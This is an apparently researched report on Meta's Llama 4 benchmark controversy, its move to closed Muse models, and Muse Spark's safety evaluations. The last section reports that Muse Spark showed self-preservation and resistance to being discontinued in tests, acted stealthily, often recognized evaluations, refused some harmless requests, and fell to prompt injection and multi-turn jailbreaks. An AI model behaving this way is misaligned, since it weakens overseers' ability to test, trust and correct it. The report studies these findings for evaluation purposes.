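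They also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In both cases the margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain some or all of the difference. But a leaderboard ranks by the measured score, so a company that published only the better result would have moved up several places.

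Luck alone cannot explain Llama 4's gap of at least 130 points. With the wider margin of error, the best of 50 equally good versions would gain only about 24 points by chance. Most of the gap must come from real differences between the experimental model and the downloadable one, which fits Meta's description of the experimental model as optimized for chat. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not show how much choosing the best of them contributed to the experimental model's score of 1417.

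Private testing may also have helped Meta by supplying examples of what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts similar to LMArena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found little benefit on other tasks, which suggests that such data can raise a model's ranking without improving it much in general. There is no public evidence on whether Meta used the data this way.

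### LMArena's reply and its new rules

LMArena disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain reflected a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as people cast new votes after release. The calculation above gives 13 points for a similar case, so LMArena's figure is plausible for versions of equal quality.

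A developer can gain much more by choosing the best version when the versions differ in quality. LMArena argued that choosing this way is useful because it helps companies find and release the models people prefer. That is a good argument when the company releases the model it picked, but Meta released a different one.

LMArena also objected to the evidence about training data, because a language model, not people, judges the answers in ArenaHard. It denied favoring large companies, and said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as LMArena's systems could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and believed that only some developers knew they could enter several versions. Private testing can be open to everyone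 and still mostly benefit large companies, because they have more models to test.

The organization is now called Arena, and its current rules address the Llama 4 problem. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks. The developer of an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick on the leaderboard without releasing it.

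Arena did less about private testing. It marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, which should reduce the effect of luck. But developers can still test several versions in private and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a few private models at a time, such as three.

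### Did Meta train Llama 4 on test questions?

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard benchmarks. A model trained on the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that".

The evidence about LMArena does not settle whether Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions. Tuning a model to please LMArena's voters is different, because the site has no fixed answers to memorize. Heise notes that developers train on almost everything they can find online, which often includes common benchmarks. A company could therefore train on test questions by accident, and Al-Dahle's denial may refer only to doing so deliberately.

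Early users reported uneven results, which Al-Dahle blamed on services that had not yet set up the models properly. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and the services would need several days to get them working properly. Independent testers later raised some early scores. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers that Llama 4 phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on its index and Maverick from 49 to 50. But setup problems don't explain the gap on LMArena well, because the downloadable Maverick was still missing from the top of the leaderboard six weeks after launch.

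Yann LeCun gave a more damaging account when he left Meta. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In a longer quotation in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

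LeCun was describing a choice among models, not training on test questions. If his account covers more benchmarks than LMArena's, no single model may have achieved all the results that Meta advertised. He does not identify the benchmarks or the models in the quotations, so outsiders cannot tell how many results this affected. His account calls for some caution because he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta. But he had been its chief AI scientist, and his account fits the one case that outsiders could check, LMArena.

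Meta also advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which was hard to reconcile with how well the model worked. Meta had trained it on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of that length. As evidence, Meta showed that Scout could find a specific piece of information in a very long text and predict code across 10 million tokens. Lambert considers the first test necessary but not sufficient.

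The Llama 4 models did much worse on Fiction.live, which tests whether models can follow a complicated story. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Scout may be able to accept 10 million tokens, but that figure is a poor guide to how much it can understand, which is what most buyers would want to know.

### What Meta disclosed about safety

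Meta devoted about 700 words of its launch post to safeguards. It said that it had filtered the training data, added safety examples in later training, and used people and programs to attack the models. The main new method was Generative Offensive Agent Testing, in which a program simulates a moderately skilled attacker who keeps trying over several turns of conversation. This is more realistic than sending single hostile prompts, and it freed Meta's human testers to look for new kinds of attack.

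Meta did not report how often these attacks succeeded, and its post gave no results on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons. The only numbers in the post's safety discussion were about political topics, which took up roughly a third of the text. Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social issues, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 did. These results do not measure whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

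Meta's Llama 3 paper had described two studies of whether the model helped attackers and given success rates for several kinds of automated attack. Comparing it with the Llama 4 launch post is not entirely fair, because the post was an announcement and Meta also published a model card. An independent survey, also titled *The Llama 4 Herd*, reproduced the card's benchmark tables and advised readers to treat the announcement's performance claims separately, as marketing. Meta may have tested Llama 4 more thoroughly than the post suggests, but readers of the post alone could not tell whether the company had repeated the Llama 3 studies, or what it would have done if they had found a danger.

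One argument for testing Llama 4 less was that Maverick was only modestly more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, and people could already download a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But a model can also add risk by being cheaper to run. Scout fits on a single data-centre chip, and Meta said it was more powerful than all earlier Llama models. If that was true, Llama 4 made abilities that had required much more hardware available to more people, including people who might misuse them.

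The version of Meta's safety framework then in force did not clearly cover Llama 4 or require Meta to publish such results. The launch post did not mention the framework or give Llama 4 a risk level. Meta began publishing preparedness reports a year later, with Muse Spark. It therefore probably broke no promise by publishing so little about Llama 4, but outsiders could not check how it had applied the new framework to its first major release after adopting it.

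When asked why the launch fell on a Saturday, Zuckerberg said, like Al-Dahle, that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready. This suggests that Meta was in a hurry, which would be unsurprising for a company that had fallen behind, but it is not evidence that Meta skipped any safety tests.

### Behemoth

Meta previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, alongside Scout and Maverick. It had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which it used 288 billion at a time. Meta called it one of the smartest language models in the world and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

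Those rivals were not the strongest available. DeepLearning.AI reported that the early version of Behemoth, Meta's largest model, trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Behemoth would not have closed Meta's gap with reasoning models. In a less prominent part of its post, Meta limited its claim of state-of-the-art results to non-reasoning models.

Meta said it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was still training, and it gave no release date. Meta never released Behemoth. The company's next flagship, Muse Spark, came a year later.

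Meta gave a reason unrelated to safety for holding Behemoth back in April 2025. In 2023, it had said it was delaying one size of Llama 2 because it had not finished red-teaming it. Behemoth's absence is much weaker evidence of caution than that delay, since a company has little reason to publish a model that is very expensive to run and worse than its competitors'.

Meta did release some of what Behemoth had learned. It trained Maverick partly by distillation from Behemoth, in which a smaller model learns to match both a larger model's predictions and the correct answers in its training data. Meta said this made Maverick substantially better. A developer that withholds a large model as too dangerous would also have to test any smaller models trained on its outputs, because they may have picked up some of the same abilities.

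## Why did Meta close its best models, and which weights did it still publish?

In 2026 Meta stopped publishing the weights of its strongest models. By early December it had published the weights of two Muse language models: Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and Muse Spark Open, which appears to be a version of a flagship that Meta had already replaced. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said Meta held back its best models for reasons of security and performance. But senior staff were discussing a closed flagship nine months before the first Muse model came out, and Meta's decisions since then fit a plan to sell access at least as well as a concern about danger.

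### A new laboratory and talk of a closed model

In June 2025, two months after the release of Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that supplies training data. It also hired Scale's chief executive and co-founder, Alexandr Wang, who took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) Meta offered researchers at rival laboratories packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The division then spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods for training models.

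Its leaders soon questioned the open-weight policy. In July, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead (*Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model*, 2025). Meta had said in April that Behemoth was still training. The newspaper's sources said that Meta had since finished training it but had delayed the release because it performed poorly in internal tests (BusinessGhana, *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*).

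A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged", that it would keep releasing leading open models, and that it had never released everything it developed. Meta had indeed withheld Behemoth and one size of Llama 2. But from Llama 2 onwards, people had always been able to download the best language model Meta had launched, and a closed flagship would end that.

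On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that the technology would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't specify in the memo which abilities would make a model unsuitable for publication, or who would decide.

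On a call with investors that day, Zuckerberg added that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasts this with his letter from a year earlier, in which he argued that publishing any one model did not give away a big advantage. Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had changed much and said he expected Meta to remain a leader in open models.

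By December the commercial purpose was clearer. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta might launch a closed model, codenamed Avocado, in the spring so that it could charge for access. The Decoder, citing the same reporting, adds that the open approach had lost support inside Meta after Llama 4 disappointed.

These accounts came from anonymous sources, but their main facts proved correct when Meta launched a closed flagship, Muse Spark, the following April. They are also the most direct evidence that falling behind led Meta to close its models. Llama 4's failure ended support for the open strategy and brought in new leaders who were not attached to it. The failure did not show that openness had made the model weak, since DeepSeek had published a better one three months earlier.

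### From Muse Spark to Muse Ember

Shortly before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* suggested that Meta could initially offer a few versions of its new models under an open-source licence. Meta offered none at launch, saying only that it hoped to open future versions, and it published no Muse weights for the next four months.

| Muse model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Licence, or what Meta said about the weights |
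|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Withheld | Hoped to open later versions |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Withheld | No commitment found |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Withheld at launch | Promised on 10 August |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Withheld | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Withheld | Nothing at launch; later reported as staying closed |
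| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published | Muse Model License |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Withheld | No commitment found |

Meta's promise of 10 August was more generous than its later policy. It promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Three weeks later, Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3. It still planned to publish 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

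On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, again without saying whether the weights would follow. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open. Wang then said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). His statement turned a series of separate decisions into a general policy, although "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

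The latest Muse release by early December appears to be Muse Ember. Meta offers it through its API for routine work such as extracting information from documents and completing small coding tasks (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Meta compares it with its rivals' cheap models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Meta has kept Ember on its own servers too, which complicates the idea that it closes only its best models.

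### What Zuckerberg means by access

On the day of the Glimmer release, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay defending wide access to AI. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He argues that people have rarely done well by trusting an absolute power to be benevolent, and he wants superintelligence to be a tool that each person can direct.

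In the July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg had already promised superintelligence for everyone, but he treated safety partly as a reason to hold some models back. In the essay, he puts more weight on the danger of restricting access. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, counted at least 16 references to open source and interpreted the warnings about concentrated power as implicit criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic.

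However, Meta doesn't need to publish the weights to deliver much of what Zuckerberg promises in the essay. It can provide personal agents, tutors, free versions for billions of people, and an auction that sets the price of extra computing power from its own servers. People who use Muse Wonder this way can tell it what to do, but Meta still decides what the model refuses, what it costs and when to withdraw it.

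Zuckerberg's argument about power therefore supports publishing weights more strongly than offering a free app. If safety depends on many people controlling powerful AI, keeping the most powerful Muse model under Meta's control reduces safety. Meta could reply that the world needs several competing developers rather than universal access to weights, and that its own presence near the frontier reduces the power of the others. That position is defensible, but the public would have to trust one more large company.

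In September, Zuckerberg said on the Sources podcast that some laboratories were training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* notes that he wanted wide access without opening everything. He was criticizing companies for keeping models from the public altogether. Developers could pay to use Muse Wonder on the day Meta announced it, so the contrast Kitson sees between his remarks and Meta's decision to keep the model proprietary is weaker than it looks.

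### A permissive licence and a restrictive one

Meta published its two open-weight Muse models on very different terms. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics chip, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions. Apache 2.0 is more permissive than the licences Meta wrote for Llama.

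The much stronger Muse Spark Open comes with a licence that Meta wrote itself. Meta describes its commercial terms as "limited" and says that many developers can use the model for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the main conditions:

- Companies must display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model.
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta.
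- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The conditions also apply to modified versions and to the model's outputs.

The revenue limit of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, affects far more companies than Llama's equivalent rule, which applied only above 700 million monthly users. A regional supermarket chain with annual sales of $300 million would need Meta's permission to put the model in its shopping app, even if the app earned almost nothing. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar limits to get a share of the revenue when large companies sell access to the models.

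The licence's rule on outputs is unusually broad. Developers often use one model's answers to train another, and Lambert thinks the licence leaves it unclear whether they can safely do so with Muse Spark Open. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. The licence does allow internal research and applications.

Like the Llama licences, these terms do little to prevent catastrophes. Meta's licences became stricter as its models became more valuable, which is consistent with a mainly commercial purpose.

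### How far Muse Spark Open is behind Meta's best model

To measure the gap between Meta's open and closed models, we need to know which closed model Muse Spark Open came from, but its name has no version number. Lambert thinks it is much more likely to have come from Muse Spark 1.2 than 1.3. The open model scored only about one point lower than 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to publish 1.2. The name of the image file that Meta used to promote the release also contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Many observers thought instead that Meta had started from 1.3 and damaged it while making it safer, because the open model came out after 1.3 and performed worse.

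If Lambert is right, Meta published the weights 71 days after it launched the closed version. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model for only the first 28 of those days. By 15 October, Muse Spark 1.3 had been out for 43 days and the two Wonder models for three.

The difference in capability is harder to measure. The public version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored seven points higher than 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. If the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark Open's score by a point, it was about eight points behind 1.3. This is approximate because Artificial Analysis revises its index and the scores come from different months.

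Muse Wonder widened the gap between Meta's closed and open models. On standard benchmarks, Lambert placed the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He placed Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Meta had gained most of those eight points in the four weeks between Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. The open model was considerably further behind other companies' models. Based on Epoch AI's September scores, the weights the public got in October were at a level that a rival had reached a little over eight months earlier. If the safety training lowered the model's score even slightly, the lag was closer to ten months.

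A ten-week delay can work as a staged release, and it is long enough to learn something from a widely used model. But Meta's announcement mentions additional safety training without describing a trial period or anything Meta learned from one. Meta may have waited deliberately, or the preparation may have taken ten weeks and a better model happened to come out in that time.

### Did Meta close its models for security?

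Wang has given a more specific security argument than he did in October. According to *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, a Particle.news summary of a Bloomberg interview, he said Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones. Meta's safety report and April framework support his account. In the report, Meta rated the model as likely high risk before safeguards, and the framework restricts publishing the weights of such a model.

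The timing suggests that security wasn't the original reason. Wang and his colleagues were discussing a closed flagship model in July 2025, when the work that produced Muse Spark was only beginning, so test results from early training can't have prompted those talks. The results may have settled a question Meta was already considering for commercial reasons, or given it a better reason for a decision it was already likely to make.

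Meta's later behaviour also fits poorly with this explanation. About six months after deciding that Muse Spark was too risky to publish, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which was probably more capable. It scores about two and a half points higher than the original on Epoch AI's scale. A higher general score doesn't guarantee greater skill in biology, but it makes a large decline unlikely unless Meta deliberately removed that knowledge.

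One of two plausible ways to reconcile the decisions is that Meta made the later model safer. The model card, as Lambert quotes it, says that the extra training makes the model harder to misuse when people run it without surrounding safeguards, though users may be able to undo that training.

The other explanation is that other developers' models had improved. Muse Spark was slightly ahead of the strongest open-weight models in April, but Muse Spark 1.2 was behind Kimi K3 by October. A company that judges releases by marginal risk could withhold the first model and publish the second without changing its standard. Meta did not give this reason when it announced Muse Spark Open, and said only that the model met its framework's thresholds.

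### Size and the fear of helping competitors

It isn't clear what Wang meant by "performance". He may have meant Zuckerberg's earlier point that the largest models are impractical for other people to run. However, Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, even though it has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 4 Maverick, and seven companies offered access to it on the day of its release. Muse Wonder has a larger base model and may cost more to run, but people without the hardware could still use it through specialist hosting companies.

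Size is an even weaker explanation for Muse Ember, which Meta calls the smallest of its models and still offers only through the API. Meta's reason for withholding those weights can't be that nobody could use them.

Zuckerberg's worry about competitors has more support. Before Muse Spark's launch, The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta had changed its view because DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama. DeepSeek had used Meta's expensive work to make its own product more useful. The licence for Muse Spark Open, which sets conditions on outputs and modified versions, also suggests that Meta wants to limit how others build on its models.

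The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence than it seems, because R1 was already stronger than any Llama model, and DeepSeek used Llama to pass on R1's abilities to models that needed less computing power. When Zuckerberg raised the problem in July 2025, Meta had little worth copying, because its best model was behind several open-weight competitors. His concern makes more sense if it was about the models he expected the new laboratory to build.

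Meta also benefits from other developers' weights. The Decoder reports, citing Bloomberg, that the team training Avocado used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Kitson reports that Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good outcome. So Meta objects much more to competitors using its newest model than to them using the previous one.

### Why Meta still publishes weights

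Competition with China helps explain why Meta went back to publishing weights. In his August essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and argued that the United States should make its own the best in the world. He asked the government to remove obstacles for American developers, including limits on the data they can train on. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 less than four weeks earlier.

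American open models were behind Chinese ones. Lambert estimates that, without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He thinks the two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He has found that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could gain many users without matching Kimi K3.

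Meta said at launch that Muse Spark Open rivalled and sometimes outperformed leading Chinese products, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Lambert's ranking supports this claim for some Chinese models but not the best ones.

In September, Wang described Muse Spark 1.3 as better than any current Chinese model. If he was right, publishing its weights would have made an American model the best open one. Meta instead published the weaker 1.2, which was behind Kimi K3. To compete with China, Meta was willing to give away a model it had replaced, but not one it was still selling as new.

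Nolan suggests that supporting American open models gives Meta a case for government help and sets it apart from rivals after its recent models fell short of theirs. Zuckerberg had warned about losing ground to China for years, so he need not have invented the concern, but his proposed solution would also serve Meta's interests by easing the rules on it.

### Selling the newest model

Revenue explains more of Meta's choices than any of the other reasons. Griffin and Wagner report that one Meta data centre in Louisiana may cost more than $250 billion. Unless Meta's models earn money, advertising alone has to justify spending on that scale. If Meta published the weights of its best model, other companies could run it and undercut Meta's price. Griffin and Wagner also describe the Muse models as a generation that Meta could keep proprietary and charge people to use.

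The way Meta sells these models fits that description. It reserved Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its coding tool, and it planned to bring Muse Wonder to paying users of its personal agent first. Investors liked the launch, and Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.7%, Constantin reports. Publishing the previous model loses Meta little revenue, because customers who want the best performance still have to pay for the newer one. The open model can attract developers to the Muse family, and the licence lets Meta negotiate with larger companies that want to use it.

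The evidence from the first months is weaker. In April Meta used Muse Spark mainly in its own products, so it could not have earned much from selling access. But four months earlier, Bloomberg's sources had described the plan to charge customers, and in July Meta opened its API more widely. A company that plans to sell a series of models has reason to keep the first one closed even before it starts charging.

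Muse Ember best illustrates the commercial case for keeping weights closed. It is a cheap model for businesses that run large numbers of routine tasks, priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Meta advertises that it matches Claude Haiku 5.5's best score on the Artificial Analysis index at about a third of the cost. If Meta had published the weights, any hosting company could have offered the same model at the same price. Three months earlier, Meta had published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, under a licence with almost no conditions.

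## What did safety tests of the Muse models find, and did they affect release?

Meta's tests of the first Muse Spark suggested that, without safeguards, the model might substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. Three months later, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a similar level of risk in hacking. Meta added safeguards and released both models on its own servers. The test results changed how Meta released these models, but there is no public sign that they stopped a release. Muse Spark Open is harder to assess because several of the safeguards don't work on downloaded weights, and Meta released the model before the full evaluation report was available.

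### What Meta tested in the first Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and covers the three risk areas in the company's framework. Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, higher scores mean greater ability, and a dash means Meta gave no score.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
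|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 49.5 | – | 46.9 |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 51.9 | – | 48.0 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 77.5 | – | 89.9 |
| Use of biological design tools | 46.2 | 58.5 | – | 59.5 |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| Flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
| Attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 11.0 | – | – |
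| AI research tasks (AIRS-Bench) | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |

Meta left Claude out of the chemical and biological comparison because Claude refused too many questions. The rivals' hacking scores come from their own developers, who used slightly different sets of problems.

In biology, Muse Spark was about as good as its rivals at answering technical questions but worse at using specialist design software. Meta also tested it on the bottlenecks that usually stop real attackers, this time comparing it with three unnamed open-weight models. The strongest of these scored 56.3 on biological threats, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats.

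Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out Muse Spark making a material contribution to its threat scenarios, and rated the model high risk before safeguards. It could have argued that the added biological risk was small by comparing the model only with existing open models. The rating is good evidence that Meta did not use its rivals' models to excuse the risks of its own.

Muse Spark was furthest behind in hacking. Meta rated this risk moderate or lower because the model's abilities fell well short of what Meta's threat scenarios required. The model solved about two-thirds of the Cybench puzzles on a single try, but none of the ten longer attack scenarios. In this case, being behind made it easier for Meta to justify the release under a fixed standard.

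Meta also rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower. It judged Muse Spark too limited for the long, creative research projects that could make AI development outpace developers' ability to test new models. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task. But it scored 39.8 on a test of acting stealthily, compared with 14.3 for GPT-5.4 and 18.0 for Claude.

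Muse Spark's behavior was less reassuring than its limited abilities. It scored 47.7 on a test called Agentic Misalignment, where lower is better, compared with zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude and 51.4 for Gemini. Meta acknowledged that in controlled settings the model showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued.

Meta's framework, dated the day before the launch, gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on this test. Meta almost certainly knew roughly how Muse Spark had scored when it published that number, so the model's score just below it is weak evidence of safety. A higher score might not have blocked the release anyway, because the limit applies only to models with certain basic abilities, which Meta believed Muse Spark lacked.

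PropensityBench gave a better result. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, the test gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures how often it uses them. Its 5,874 scenarios add pressures such as limited resources or a reward for efficiency. Muse Spark was less likely to take harmful actions than the leading models. Outside researchers designed the test, but Meta ran it, so the result isn't fully independent evidence.

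### How safeguards lowered the rating

Under the framework, Meta could release a high-risk model only after reducing its risk to moderate or lower. Meta responded to the chemical and biological results by having the model refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, and monitoring users' behavior over longer periods. Meta had also filtered the model's training data.

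Meta tested the refusals on the system the public would use. Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0% of BioTIER questions, the biological test for which the framework suggests a minimum of 80%. Claude scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 59.2%. On questions about chemical agents, Muse Spark scored 99.4%, again the best result.

A persistent attacker could still get an unsafe answer despite a 98% refusal rate. If each dangerous question had an independent 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, someone who asked 50 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why Meta also needed to detect repeated misuse. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice the first 20 attempts and close the account.

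Muse Spark was weaker when attackers adapted to its answers. In a broader test of content that Meta's rules prohibit, automated attackers working over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 81.7% against Gemini. The test covered more than weapons, so it doesn't contradict the BioTIER result, but it suggests that refusal rates for plain questions overstate how well the model resists a determined user. An outside team of human testers also found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

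The model had larger weaknesses as an agent. It complied with 26.0% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, compared with 8.2% for Claude. On AgentDojo, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Claude. Meta treated these results as a baseline for future products, because most of the attacks needed connections to outside tools that its assistant did not yet have. That was a reasonable basis for releasing a chat assistant, provided Meta fixed the problem before connecting those tools.

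Caution also made the model less useful. Muse Spark refused 8.0% of harmless requests on a general test and 11.0% on a cybersecurity test. Its rivals' rates were similar or lower, so Meta had not simply favored helpfulness over safety.

Meta announced the preparedness report when it launched Muse Spark on 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April. If it first appeared then, people used the model for almost three weeks before they could read the evidence. The delay was tolerable because the model was closed, so Meta could still have changed or withdrawn it if a reader had found a serious mistake.

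### Muse Spark often recognized tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them. It might hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would with a real user. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive AI, tested a nearly finished version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. According to Meta, the model often called scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it.

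Meta then looked for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behavior and found some in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. They mainly involved outside tests whose public materials the model may have seen during training. Meta concluded that the problem needed more research but did not undermine its overall assessment, and released the model.

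This conclusion is strongest for chemical and biological risk. Meta had already rated this risk as high, so any hidden abilities would have added to a known concern rather than shown that Meta had wrongly judged the model safe. The low hacking and research scores depend more on the model having done its best. Meta found that the model almost never mentioned being tested during internal tests of dangerous abilities, and saw too little evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming.

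But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Meta acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone could not rule this out. Muse Spark's modest results elsewhere make this unlikely.

Evaluation awareness matters more for the tests of the model's tendencies. If Muse Spark recognized 5% of the Agentic Misalignment trials as tests and behaved well in all of those, its misbehavior rate in the other trials would be 50.2%, just above Meta's example limit. This assumes that its score of 47.7 is the percentage of trials in which it misbehaved. There is no evidence that this happened, but the score was so close to the limit that even a modest effect could have kept it below.

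When Meta prompted models to identify evaluations, Muse Spark scored 42.9, GPT-5.4 43.8 and Gemini 90.4. This suggests that Muse Spark may have been no better than its rivals at recognizing tests, but unusually likely to mention that it had. If so, Apollo's finding may be partly a warning about other models that recognize tests without mentioning it.

Meta deserves credit for giving Apollo access and reporting an unwelcome finding in its launch announcement. However, Apollo tested a version so close to launch that Meta had little time to retrain the model without delaying the release. The finding led to further analysis but apparently did not change the release.

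### Muse Spark 1.1: a warning about hacking

In June, Meta separately assessed Contemplating, a mode of the same model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the existing safeguards were still adequate, and Meta released the mode in its assistant.

Muse Spark 1.1 needed more work because it was much better at hacking and Meta planned to offer it to outside developers. They could connect it to tools and write their own instructions, which gave attackers more opportunities. Meta based its assessment on this riskier use and let a small group of outside users try the model before the full launch. The evaluation report came out on launch day, 9 July.

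| Hacking test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
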